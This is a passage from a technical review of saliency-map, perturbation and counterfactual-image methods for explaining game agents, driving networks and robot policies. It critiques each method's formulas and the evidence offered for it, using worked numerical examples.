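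Rosynski and colleagues' best evidence for the maps is that the gradients helped them find a bug. One Seaquest agent scored 3,000 to 3,500 points, about as many as a similar agent, so its score didn't suggest a fault. Its network had two streams, a value stream to estimate how good the situation was and another to estimate the advantage of each move. The gradients in the value stream were strong but chaotic, and they traced the problem to two programming mistakes there. Adebayo and colleagues had argued in 2018 that guided backpropagation works much like an edge detector, which needs no trained network. An edge detector would have produced the same picture for both streams, so the bug counts against the strong version of that claim, that the maps don't depend on the network. It doesn't refute the weaker version, since a map can trace edges and still change when the network is wired wrongly.

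The maps were much less useful for explaining individual moves. Rosynski and colleagues expected Grad-CAM to highlight the fish that the agent was chasing or avoiding, but found no sign that it did. In another agent's value stream, guided backpropagation highlighted the oxygen bar, although the agent had never learned to surface for air. That highlight may well be faithful to the agent's estimate of future reward, but it explains none of the agent's moves. The same agent stayed in a narrow band of water, and fish in that band had stronger gradients than fish elsewhere. Rosynski and colleagues conclude that the agent would cope badly if fish began to arrive from other directions. This prediction is reasonable, but they did not change the game to test it.

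### Driving networks

NVIDIA's engineers wanted a saliency map that a test car could compute while driving. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) designed *VisualBackProp* to work without gradients because, they argued, a neuron can have a large gradient and contribute little. The method averages the feature maps in each convolutional layer, which leaves one grid per layer. It enlarges the deepest grid to the size of the one before it, multiplies the two cell by cell, and repeats this with the result until it reaches the image. A pixel is bright in the final map if the neurons above it are active in every layer. Computing one map took 2.0 milliseconds, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides the output among the neurons of each layer in turn, working back to the image.

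Bojarski and colleagues also give a theoretical defence. They define a pixel's contribution as a sum over all paths P from that pixel to the last convolutional layer,

φ = γ Σ_P Π_e w_e a_e / (a_e + b_e),

where γ is the pixel's value and w_e, a_e and b_e are the weight, activation and bias at each step e of the path. VisualBackProp computes γ Σ_P Π_e a_e, up to a constant, so the weights have dropped out. They argue that this matters little when the filters are small, because there are then few paths. That is hard to accept. A weight can be negative, in which case an active neuron suppresses the next one, and VisualBackProp still counts its activity as a contribution.

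A bigger gap is that VisualBackProp uses only a network's convolutional layers. NVIDIA's steering network, PilotNet, has five of these, followed by three fully connected layers that its designers meant to act as the controller. If someone replaced those last three layers with a rule that always steers straight ahead, the map would not change. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) argues similarly that a method that ignores these layers can hardly be said to find the regions behind the output.

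Establishing the link to steering therefore requires an experiment, which Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) ran in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*. Their maps of PilotNet highlighted lane markings, the lower edges of cars and the grass beside an unmarked road, but not a line from a pedestrian crossing. To check these maps, they selected all pixels above a brightness threshold and widened the selected regions by 30 pixels. They then shifted only those regions sideways and recorded the change in PilotNet's output, the inverse of the turning radius. For comparison, they shifted only the background, and then the whole image.

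Over 200 images, PilotNet's median steering change grew in proportion to how far the salient regions were shifted, and was nearly as large as when the whole image was shifted. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. Because this test intervenes on the input, it is far better evidence than the appearance of the maps. It shows that the selected regions together contain most of the information PilotNet uses to steer.

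The test doesn't show that the method is good at selecting the pixels that matter. Bojarski and colleagues did not compare their salient regions with others of the same total size, and a crude edge detector's output, widened by the same 30 pixels, might have captured the road markings equally well. The test also moves all the salient regions at once, so it can't show whether a particular object affects steering. For example, the maps highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle of a kind that the researchers believed was absent from the training data, but PilotNet might have steered identically without it.

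*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) reports that PilotNet's output was by then a whole trajectory. A gradient map would have needed a new choice of y, but VisualBackProp could stay the same because its calculation doesn't use the output.

### Can a small network be audited this way?

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, built a steering network whose controller has just 19 neurons and 253 connections and receives 32 features from a convolutional network. Hasani reports in AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) that the network focuses on the curbside and the horizon, and that the researchers can identify the role of every cell in any driving decision.

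A controller of 19 neurons is small enough to study cell by cell, but its 253 connections can account for only a small part of the 75,000 trainable parameters that AIhub reports for the whole system. Most of the rest must be in the convolutional network, which determines what the 32 features are. If the saliency maps come from VisualBackProp, which Lechner and colleagues cite, they cover this network but not the 19 neurons. An auditor could then see what the features respond to and, separately, what the controller does, but not which part of the road changed the steering.

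Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues certainly used VisualBackProp in the follow-up work, *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks* (2021), where they trained drones to fly to a red cube. The maps for the small controller stayed on the cube, while those for three other recurrent networks did not. They conclude that the drone's "learned attention profile" on the images causes its navigation. Hasani told MIT News (2021) that because the networks reason causally, "we can know and point out how they function and make decisions".

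The convolutional layers respond strongly to the cube, but the map can't show that the drone steers by it, because the drone could be steering by something else those layers respond to. Vorbach and colleagues also report that only networks of this type completed the tasks in closed-loop flight, which is good evidence that they fly better. To establish that the cube causes the steering, someone would have to move it in the image and see whether the drone turned.

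### Gradient-weighted attention in a VLA

For a VLA with a flow-matching decoder, Agrawal and colleagues combine the two kinds of map, using gradients to decide which attention weights count. Their method, GRAF-VLA, begins with a single number,

φ = Σ_t ‖f(Z_t, C, t)‖²,

where f is the decoder's output at denoising step t, Z_t the partly denoised actions and C the context, a sequence of vectors for the images, the instruction and the robot's state. Evo-1 takes 32 steps. They cut the gradient between steps, so one backward pass gives the sum of 32 separate gradients, each leading straight back to C. The cut leaves out anything the image contributes to a late step by way of an early one. If f is the usual flow-matching update, the random starting noise also affects how much each output counts.

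In each attention head, the method multiplies every weight A by its gradient G = ∂φ/∂A and discards negative products:

Γ = ReLU(G ⊙ A)

A connection scores highly if the network uses it heavily and using it more would increase φ, and scores zero if using it more would reduce φ. The method then averages over heads, giving more weight to those whose positive gradients fall on large attention weights. It also gives more weight to later layers and to layers with larger gradients.

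Relevance flows along two paths. In the backbone, the vision-language part of the policy, each token starts out relevant only to itself, and each of 14 layers mixes in the relevance of the tokens it attends to. At the end, the method removes each token's relevance to itself and averages over all 1,024 tokens. In the decoder, 50 action tokens read from the context, so the method adds up the weighted attention over eight blocks, normalises it at each denoising step and averages over steps and action tokens. It rescales both sets of scores to the same mean and spread, written z below, and combines them:

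r = β · z(r_backbone) + (1 − β) · z(r_decoder)

The scores for the image patches and for the words of the instruction are scaled separately, so that each set sums to one. Comparing the brightness of a patch with that of a word therefore can't show whether the policy relied more on the camera or on the instruction.

The robot's state enters after the backbone, so the method scores it separately. For each reading s_k, it computes gradient times input, s_k · ∂φ/∂s_k, sets negative values to zero and scales the result by the decoder's relevance for the state as a whole. A reading of zero therefore always gets a score of zero.

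Agrawal and colleagues tuned the weight on the backbone path (β), the sharpness of the weighting over heads, and the preference for later layers in each path. They chose the values whose maps did best in closed-loop masking and insertion tests, using different random seeds from the final evaluation. On both benchmarks β was 0.9, which gives a tenth of the weight to the decoder, the part that produces the movement, although the backbone path still depends on the decoder through the gradients.

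A search set the preference for later backbone layers to 0.9 on the Meta-World benchmark and 0.3 on LIBERO. Before gradients are taken into account, these values give the last of the 14 layers 59% and 26% of the weight, respectively. The network doesn't determine this preference, so an engineer with a new robot would have to repeat the search, which takes several hundred test runs per setting.

In one LIBERO run, the instruction was to put the bowl on the plate. At the start, GRAF-VLA assigned most of the word relevance to "bowl" but most of the image relevance to a bottle standing nearby. Hiding the patches that GRAF-VLA ranks highest harms Evo-1 far more than hiding random ones, so the maps are informative on average, but that doesn't establish what happened in this frame. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the bottle may influence the planned motion as an obstacle near the arm's path.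 It may also be a cue like the lamp, and the gradient can't distinguish between these explanations. Painting the bottle out of both camera images, with the same starting noise, would at least show whether the movement depends on it.

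## What does hiding part of the image reveal?

Perturbation saliency extends the painting-out test for Evo-1's bottle to the whole image. It hides one region, measures how much the action changes, colours that region on a map by the size of the change, and moves on to the next. It needs no access to gradients or attention weights, so it works on any policy that someone can run. It also tests large changes to the image rather than the infinitesimal ones behind a gradient. But the map depends on what replaces the hidden region, how many regions are hidden at once, and how the change in output is converted into a score.

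### Blurring one spot at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, designed a method that researchers still use. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts it to the activity of a hidden layer. Greydanus and colleagues did not want to cover regions with a grey square, because a square adds colour and edges of its own and might, for example, make a classifier more confident that it sees an elephant. They blur a small spot instead:

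Φ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here I is the current frame, A is a copy blurred over about three pixels, and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. M is a spot with values close to 1 at its centre that fade towards 0 over several pixels. Φ is therefore blurred at the centre of the spot and unchanged far from it. If the spot covers the ball in Pong, the blur spreads the ball over nearby pixels, so the frame gives the agent less precise information about the ball's position.

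The score for a spot is half the squared change in the agent's logits π_u:

S_π = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(Φ)‖²

The agents also estimate their future reward V, and this estimate has a separate map, S_V = ½ (V(I) − V(Φ))². Greydanus and colleagues compute both scores at every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 256 spots for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels. They enlarge the maps and show the policy's in blue and the value estimate's in red.

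The policy and value maps can differ considerably. In Space Invaders, an alien became salient for the policy while the agent was aiming at it, and for the value estimate after the agent had fired. The value map alone would show what the agent expected to be rewarded for, but little about why it moved.

Greydanus and colleagues point out that their score approximates a gradient taken in the direction of the blur. They suggest that their maps are easier to interpret because a blur is a visibly meaningful change to the image, unlike the speckle that an ordinary gradient may favour.

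Using logits is harder to defend. Adding 1 to every logit leaves the agent's probabilities unchanged, yet gives a score of 3 for an agent with six moves. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits over probabilities because the maps looked sharper, a reason based on the maps' plausibility.

The researchers' best evidence comes from agents with a known flaw. They added a few pixels to the top of each frame that encoded an expert agent's most probable move, then trained agents to predict the expert's moves. Control agents received random values in those pixels. Both kinds scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games and helped students judge which agent had the sounder strategy. This was an easy test for the maps, since the hint was small, always in the same place and easily destroyed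 by a blur.

The maps were also useful for debugging. They showed a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent tracking the corridors and ignoring the ghosts, so the researchers checked the reward and found no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. While the ball was approaching, the agent's own paddle was salient and the ball was not. They infer that the game is so predictable that the agent needs little from each frame, and that it has overfitted to this one opponent. That may be true, but the agent's network has a memory and the method blurs only the latest frame. The agent could be following the ball closely from earlier frames. Blurring the ball once would then change little, even if the agent would play very badly with the ball blurred in every frame.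 Testing the agent against a different opponent would help show whether it has overfitted.

To study the memory itself, they shrank its values by 1% and measured the effect on the policy. In Pong and Breakout the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They acknowledge that the agent may simply be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

### Hiding whole objects

A blurred spot can cover half a ghost and part of the wall behind it. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, therefore hide one object at a time. Their software finds the objects by comparing the screen with stored pictures of them, then paints over each one in the background colour. The score is

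w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a),

where Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the future reward for making move a in state s, and s_o is the same state without the object. The sign is informative. A positive score marks a "good" object, whose removal lowers the expected reward, and a negative score marks a "bad" one. The cost grows with the number of objects, which is small in these games.

Painting over an object works well on Atari screens because the background is mostly one flat colour, so a screen without the ghost still looks like the game. In an image of the robot's desk, someone has to invent what lies behind the cup. The method also scores only the objects on its list. It would have missed the empty points beside the ship that influenced Mott and colleagues' agent in Space Invaders, and it would miss an unlisted lamp on the desk.

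An object can also raise or lower the expected reward without explaining the agent's move. If removing a ghost raises the expected reward of going left, right, up and down by the same amount, the ghost gets a large negative score even though the agent would have made the same choice without it.

### Explaining one move

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it changes the value of the position enormously, so the methods of Greydanus and Iyer both mark it as salient. Removing a black pawn changes the value of a different bishop move, which alters the overall policy and makes the pawn salient too.

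Puri and colleagues' method, SARFA, tries to exclude both. It first turns the values of all moves into shares with a softmax, the function that also produces attention weights, and computes Δp, the drop in the chosen move's share when a piece disappears. If every move loses the same amount, Δp is zero. It then computes the shares of the remaining moves among themselves and measures how much these shift, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and K, where K = 1/(1 + D):

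S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A small example shows how this behaves. Suppose an agent values three moves at 2, 1 and 0 and makes the first.

| Effect of hiding a region | New values | Iyer and colleagues' score | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every move loses 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0 |
| The chosen move loses 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.62 |
| The third move gains 2 | 2, 1, 2 | 0 | 0.36 |

SARFA handles the first two rows as intended. The last row is the pawn case, which Puri and colleagues want to score low, but here the correction barely helps. Including D lowers the score only from 0.39 to 0.36. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two terms, so K has little effect until it falls to about the size of Δp. SARFA scores also depend on the units of reward, so dividing all rewards by ten would change the scores but not the agent's best move.

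It isn't obvious that the pawn should score low. Removing it makes the other bishop move more attractive, so the pawn is part of the reason Stockfish chose its move over that one. Someone who asks why the bishop went to one square rather than the other would want to know about the pawn.

To compare the methods, Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles, and SARFA's maps agreed with the players best. This agreement measures how plausible the maps are to people, not how well they explain Stockfish's choices, because Stockfish may value a piece for reasons the players didn't consider. SARFA also needs a list of alternative moves. OpenVLA's 256 bins per number could serve as one, but a flow-matching policy outputs continuous movements and has no such list.

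### Random masks

Hiding one thing at a time misses any cue that has a backup. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many regions at once, at random, and look for the regions whose presence goes with a high output. They built the method for image classifiers. It draws a grid of 7 by 7 cells, keeps each cell with probability one half and blacks out the rest. It enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random distance and runs the classifier on what remains. After thousands of such masks, the score of a pixel λ is

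S(λ) = E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1],

where f is the classifier's score for the label and M is the mask. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes this as the mean prediction when the mask includes the pixel. In one photograph of sheep, a classifier had also detected a cow, and the map for "cow" picked out the one black sheep.

The coarse grid leaves far fewer combinations to sample than masking every pixel independently, and it avoids speckle that can change a network's output erratically. Even with the grid, Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, and some of their maps were still noisy.

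In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted random masks to robot policies. Their Interventional Significance Score (ISS) rates a region by how much the action changes when the region is hidden. They applied ISS to π0.5 with three cameras and report that it follows changes in the action more closely than attention does. The algorithm takes six steps to score one moment in a run.

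1. Run the policy on the original images V and record its action a*.
2. Draw a 7 by 7 grid, keep each cell with probability p, and enlarge the grid into a mask m that is 1 where the image stays and 0 where it goes.
3. Fill the hidden parts from a blurred copy: V′ = V ⊙ m + V_blur ⊙ (1 − m).
4. Run the policy on V′ and compute the squared change in the action, δ = ‖a′ − a*‖².
5. Add δ to the score of every location that the mask hides.
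6. Repeat this for N masks, then divide every score by N(1 − p), the number of masks expected to hide any one location.

For a whole recording, the method does this at regular intervals and interpolates between the resulting maps.

Zhang and colleagues use p in two senses. In the algorithm, it is the probability of keeping a cell, and the division by N(1 − p) makes sense only with that definition. In the description of tuning, they call it the masking probability. The appendix uses the first sense, so their chosen value of 0.3 most likely keeps 30% of the image and blurs 70%. Anyone who reimplements ISS from the description of tuning would instead keep 70% and get different maps.

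They chose p = 0.3 and N = 100 because that combination changed the action least, which is an odd way to tune them. A mask that hid nothing would change the action even less, but it would reveal nothing about the policy. Adding masks should also only reduce the sampling noise in a map, so it is hard to see why 200 would be worse than 100.

Computing one action took 0.079 seconds, and one map with 100 masks took 5.18 seconds, about 66 times as long. The time grows in proportion to the number of masks. In the simulations, the policy plans a new movement every 0.4 seconds, so a robot would make about thirteen more decisions before its first map was ready. This is too slow for live monitoring but acceptable for studying a recording. Zhang and colleagues argue that ISS takes little computation compared with hiding each of the 768 patches in the three camera images separately. At the resolution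 of their grid, though, hiding one cell at a time would take only 147 runs, so the main benefit of random masks is that they test combinations of cells.

The theory behind ISS differs from the algorithm. The formal definition replaces one patch at a time with an average patch vector and measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy's action distributions before and after. The algorithm hides many patches together, fills them with blur and measures a squared distance. Zhang and colleagues prove that the divergence is proportional to the squared distance if the policy's actions follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread:

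D = ‖μ − μ′‖² / (2σ²),

where μ and μ′ are the mean actions and σ is the spread. A flow-matching policy such as π0.5 need not produce such a distribution.

When several different actions are reasonable, the measured effect of hiding part of the image depends on how the policy's actions are compared. Suppose an obstacle stands in front of the arm, and the policy passes it on the left (−1) half the time and on the right (+1) the other half, so its mean action is 0. If hiding the obstacle makes the arm go straight ahead every time, the mean is still 0. Comparing means therefore shows no effect, although the arm would now hit the obstacle. Comparing single actions can instead exaggerate the effect. A trivial change to the image may switch the policy from left to right, which gives the hidden region a very high score even though either route avoids the obstacle.

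### When two cues carry the same information

Suppose the lamp appears in both the front camera and the wrist camera, and either view is enough to steer the arm. Let c₁ and c₂ be 1 when the policy can see the lamp in each view and 0 when it can't, and let the action be

a = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂).

With both views intact, a = 1. The gradient with respect to c₁ is 1 − c₂ = 0, and the gradient with respect to c₂ is also 0. Hiding the lamp in one view leaves a at 1, but hiding it in both reduces a to 0. Gradient saliency and one-at-a-time masking would therefore both give the lamp a score of zero, although it completely determines the action.

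ISS does detect it. If each mask hides a random half of the patches, a mask that hides the first view of the lamp also hides the second view half the time. The action changes by 1 only when both views are hidden, so each view's score is 0.5.

Suppose a third patch shows a bare wall and has no effect on the action. A mask that hides the wall also hides both views of the lamp a quarter of the time, so the wall's score is 0.25. Every irrelevant patch receives this minimum score, which reflects the average effect of hiding the other patches in the mask.

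The height of the floor depends on p, the share of the image kept. In this example, a view of the lamp scores 1 − p and the wall scores (1 − p)². Zhang and colleagues' setting of 0.3 could mean the share kept or the share hidden. If it is the share kept, the scores are 0.7 and 0.49, and the wall looks 70% as important as the lamp. If it is the share hidden, p is 0.7, the scores are 0.3 and 0.09, and the wall looks only 30% as important.

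The floor needs to be subtracted from any figure that adds up scores, including one version of Zhang and colleagues' Nuisance Mass Ratio, a measure of how much importance falls on irrelevant regions. They argue that subtraction is unnecessary because the floor doesn't affect the ranking of the patches, but that reasoning holds only for rankings. If an image has the two views of the lamp and 98 patches of wall, and half the patches are hidden at random, the lamp's scores add up to 1 and the wall's to 24.5, so 96% of the total lies on patches that have no effect. Subtracting the average δ over all masks, here 0.25, would bring the wall to zero and leave 0.25 for each view of the lamp.

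Sampling also adds some error. With 100 masks, the score of a wall patch typically differs from 0.25 by about 0.07, so a few of the 98 wall patches may have scores close to the lamp's.

ISS also can't show that the two views are redundant. If a different policy averages them, a = (c₁ + c₂)/2, hiding one view changes the action by 0.5. With half the patches hidden, each view scores 0.625 and the wall scores 0.375, so each view again scores 0.25 after subtracting the floor. The corrected map is therefore the same for a policy that needs only one view and a policy that needs both. To tell these policies apart, the engineer has to hide each view separately and then both together. A score of zero from hiding one region means that the policy didn't need that region in that frame, given its other inputs.

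### What to put in the gap

Any replacement for the hidden pixels adds some information as well as removing some. Petsiuk and colleagues mention that a classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon. A blur avoids such sharp edges but may remove too little. They found that a good classifier can usually fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings and the coarse shapes that remain. A blur of three pixels is enough to smear the ball in an 80-pixel game frame, but a cup that fills a quarter of a camera image would still be recognisable after the same blur.

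Blurring a surface of uniform colour leaves the image unchanged, so the score is zero. If a policy had learned to identify the desk from the colour of a plain wall, blurring would not reveal this.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Making Foresight Actionable* how much the choice of replacement can matter. They studied a humanoid robot controlled by a world action model whose action head reads the internal vectors of a video generator. They replaced these vectors one position at a time and measured how much the predicted movement changed. In one example, when they used an average vector as the replacement, a person in the background was the most influential part of the scene. When they used zeros, the entire irrelevant background had a strong influence.

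Qiu and colleagues take both maps as evidence that the policy is sensitive to things it should ignore, but the maps highlight different things. A person probably differs more from an average vector than a stretch of wall does, so replacing the person is a bigger change. A vector of zeros may be unlike anything the action head received in training, in which case it could disturb the movement wherever it appears. Qiu and colleagues also scale each map from 0 to 1, so its brightest region looks equally bright whether the movement changed by a millimetre or by ten centimetres.

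To quantify the comparison, they then marked the area where hand and object meet, replaced the vectors there, and divided the change in the action by the change from replacing a sample of background vectors. A ratio above 1 means the contact area affects the action more than the background does. They did this for the original policy and for one trained with their method, AGRA. AGRA pulls the video generator's vectors towards those of DINOv2, a vision network that separates objects from their surroundings well. It raised the robot's success rate with familiar objects from 34% to 80%.

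| Replacement | Original policy | With AGRA |
|---|---|---|
| Average vector | 8.41 | 10.31 |
| Vectors swapped with ones from outside the area | 8.36 | 10.19 |
| Zeros | 1.95 | 2.82 |
| Shuffled vectors | 0.99 | 1.01 |

Depending on the replacement, the area of contact matters to the same policy either eight times as much as the background or no more than the background. The average vector and the swap agree closely, perhaps because both insert something the action head could plausibly have received, so I trust them more than the zeros. They also suggest that the example with the person in the background is unusual, since even the original policy depends far more on the area of contact across the annotated samples. The comparison between the two policies is more reliable than either set of numbers, because AGRA has the higher ratio in every row, although the difference for shuffled vectors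 is negligible.

Because the network mixes information between positions, a strong effect at the person's position doesn't show that the person's pixels matter. Qiu and colleagues would have had to edit the camera image to show that.

Editing the camera image also gives the policy an unfamiliar input, because no training demonstration contains a black rectangle or a blurred disc over the cup. When the action changes, the cause may be the missing cup or the policy's reaction to the patch, and the size of the change doesn't show which. Shi and colleagues, whose results for the gripper varied so much with the fill, interpret each loss according to the region masked and the type of fill. The problem is worse with ISS, because at p = 0.3 most of every test image is blurred.

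Agrawal and colleagues remove a patch's content at an early point inside the network, instead of altering the photograph, and keep the patch's place in the sequence. This avoids creating an artificial edge in the image, but the layers after that point still receive an unusual input.

Unfamiliar inputs can also hide a policy's dependence on part of the image. Zhang and colleagues cite reports that some VLAs act much the same even when the images are completely masked. Such a policy may default to the movement it learned as typical for the task. If the cup is in its usual place, that movement is nearly correct, and hiding the cup changes the action very little. The same mask would have a larger effect if the cup were somewhere unusual, so the test is worth repeating in scenes where the typical movement would fail.

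### Holding the noise fixed

With a flow-matching policy, a careless comparison also attributes the effect of the random starting noise to the mask. If the noise is drawn afresh for each run and has the same effect on average with and without the mask, the expected squared change is

E‖a′ − a‖² = ‖μ′ − μ‖² + 2σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the action due to noise. Suppose hiding the lamp shifts the gripper by 1 centimetre on average, and noise alone scatters it with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. The lamp's expected score is then 1 + 8 = 9, and the score of a blank wall is 8. With the same noise in both runs, and if the mask only shifts the movement, the scores are 1 and 0.

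Agrawal and colleagues use matching noise for this reason. Zhang and colleagues' proof that ISS is unbiased also assumes that the masked image fully determines the action, which is true of π0.5 only if the noise stays fixed.

One fixed draw isn't enough either, because the arm may pass the obstacle on the left with one draw and on the right with another, and different parts of the image may matter for each route. The engineer should repeat the comparison with several draws, using the same draw for the original and the masked image each time, and look at the separate results before averaging them.

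## Which changed image would have made the robot act differently?

Hiding the lamp can show that the arm's movement depends on it, but not which of its properties matters. The policy may respond to the lamp's position, its colour or the light it throws on the desk, and a mask removes all three at once. A counterfactual image makes a more specific change. *STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that has stopped at a traffic light. A saliency map can highlight the light, but a second image with the light turned green is needed to show that the car stopped because the light was red.

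### The nearest image with a different action

Finding a counterfactual image is an optimisation problem. For an original image x and a policy π, the counterfactual is

x′ = argmin d(x, x̃), subject to π(x̃) ∈ B and x̃ ∈ M,

where d measures how different two images are, B is the set of actions that would count as different, and M is the set of realistic images. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, give this form for image classifiers. A counterfactual is valid if the policy's action really falls in B. Closeness to the original and realism need scores of their own.

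For a game agent, B can be a single move. A robot arm needs a range, because almost any change to the image shifts its continuous outputs a little, and a command that differs by a tenth of a millimetre doesn't explain why the arm went left. Remman and Lekkas (2025), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, let the user set a lower bound B₀ and an upper bound B₁ for each output ŷ. Their search minimises a penalty that is zero inside the range and grows outside it:

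loss(ŷ) = 0 if B₀ ≤ ŷ ≤ B₁, otherwise min(|ŷ − B₀|, |ŷ − B₁|).

For the cup robot, an engineer might ask for the gripper to end the action chunk 8 to 12 centimetres further right, and leave the other outputs free. With a flow-matching policy, the engineer also has to decide how many draws of the starting noise must produce an action in that range.

In *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) look by default for a small change in the input that causes a large change in the action. The user doesn't have to choose a target range for the action, but the result depends on how the designer weighs the size of the input change against the size of the action change.

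Most image methods replace the strict conditions with a weighted sum, loss(π(x̃)) + λ · d(x, x̃), and minimize it by gradient descent. If the search can alter every pixel freely, it usually ends in an adversarial perturbation, a faint speckle that changes the network's output but is invisible to people. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that such an image often satisfies validity and closeness and fails only on plausibility, their name for realism. The usual remedy is to search only among images that a generative network can produce.

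Bender and colleagues warn that this remedy is incomplete, because a network can also respond erratically to realistic images. If moving the lamp three millimetres turns the gripper right but moving it six millimetres turns the gripper back, the first image is valid, close and realistic, but it shows little about how the policy generally uses the lamp. Researchers could detect this by continuing the same change past the counterfactual and checking whether the action continues to change.

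### Game frames

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained a generator to draw Atari frames from the agent's probabilities for each move and a 16-number code that describes the frame. They also trained a second network to predict the probabilities from the code, and adjusted the code to make those predictions fail. This removed as much information about the agent's choice from the code as possible, so the generator had to get that information from the probabilities.

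To make a counterfactual, they keep the code fixed and change the probabilities. Giving the wanted move a probability of 1 could produce unrealistic frames, since real agents seldom output such a distribution. They search instead in a compressed version of the agent's last hidden layer, which has 256 numbers:

z* = argmin ‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z, a′)).

Here z₀ represents the original frame and π(z, a′) is the probability of the wanted move a′. The first term keeps the agent's internal state close to the original, and the second rewards a high probability for the new move. The generator then draws a frame from the old code and the new probabilities. In Q*bert, where the character hops between cubes of a pyramid, one counterfactual shows the cube up and to the right as already visited, and the character would hop up and to the left instead.

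To test realism, Olson and colleagues asked 30 people to rate Space Invaders frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, counterfactual frames 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down generator 1.93. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that they look alike, because a test with 30 people could miss a real gap of nearly a point. One of their counterfactuals for Seaquest showed two submarines, although the player has only one and the training data never contained two.

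The generator's training includes no test of whether the agent would make the wanted move when given the finished frame. Olson and colleagues rejected scoring frames by the probability the agent gives that move, because adversarial images and obvious fakes can also score high. They are right that a high probability isn't sufficient, but even a realistic frame isn't a counterfactual if the agent responds to it with some other move.

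Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, ran that check on the older method and on their own. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists both among the few methods then available for reinforcement learning agents. Huber and colleagues sort frames into groups according to the move the agent chooses, then train a generator to turn a frame from one group into a frame from another, much as image translators turn horses into zebras. The training loss has three parts:

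1. A discriminator tries to tell generated frames from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realism.
2. The discriminator also learns to predict the agent's move from a frame, and the generator learns to produce frames that it assigns to the wanted move.
3. The generator has to restore the original frame when it translates its own output back, which discourages needless changes.

They score validity as the share of frames on which the agent makes the wanted move. An agent that moved at random would score about 20% in their version of Ms. Pac-Man, which has five moves, and 17% in Space Invaders, which has six.

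| Agent | Olson and colleagues' method | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, normal reward | 28% | 59% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded only for power pills | 20% | 49% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded for survival | 20% | 46% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% |
| Space Invaders, blind to its own cannon | 17% | 53% |

In four of the five rows, the older method barely beats chance or doesn't beat it at all. Its frames may still help show what an agent ignores. Olson and colleagues' counterfactuals never moved the cannon for the agent that couldn't see it, which helped viewers identify that agent as faulty. But a caption such as "The agent would move right in this frame" would usually be false.

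The test has a flaw that may affect both columns. The agents take four successive frames as input, but the generator edits only the latest one, so Huber and colleagues feed the agent four copies of the edited frame. Nothing moves across these copies, so they don't show which way a ghost is heading. Four copies of the original frame might already change the agent's move, which is worth checking before attributing a different move to the edit.

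Closeness has two scores, both computed on the S colour values of the frame s and its counterfactual s′:

proximity = 1 − ‖s − s′‖₁ / (255 · S)

sparsity = 1 − (number of changed values) / S

Proximity was between 0.992 and 0.998 for every agent and both methods, so it hardly distinguishes them. Most of an Atari frame is background, and moving a ghost changes few pixels. Sparsity varied much more, from 0.32 to 0.97, but a change of one brightness level lowers it as much as a change from black to white. For the normal Ms. Pac-Man agent, Huber and colleagues' method left 73% of the pixel values unchanged, with a proximity of 0.997. The changed values therefore differed by about three levels out of 255 on average, which suggests that many of the changes were too faint to see.

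The agent only labels the frames used to train this generator. If ghosts usually stand on the left when the agent goes right, the generator may add a ghost on the left whether or not the agent reacts to ghosts. The validity test would reject the frame if the agent's move stayed the same, but it would not show whether a change in the move came from the ghost or from another edit in the frame.

### Driving scenes

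A street scene offers many more ways to change a decision than a game frame. Jacob and colleagues list the colour of a traffic light, the road markings, the visibility and the arrival of a pedestrian. Their generator narrows the search by keeping the scene's layout fixed. One network labels every pixel as road, car, tree and so on, giving a map S. Another describes the appearance of each class c with a code z_c. The search changes only the codes:

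minimise loss(M(G(S, z)), y) + λ Σ_c ‖z_c − z_c⁰‖²,

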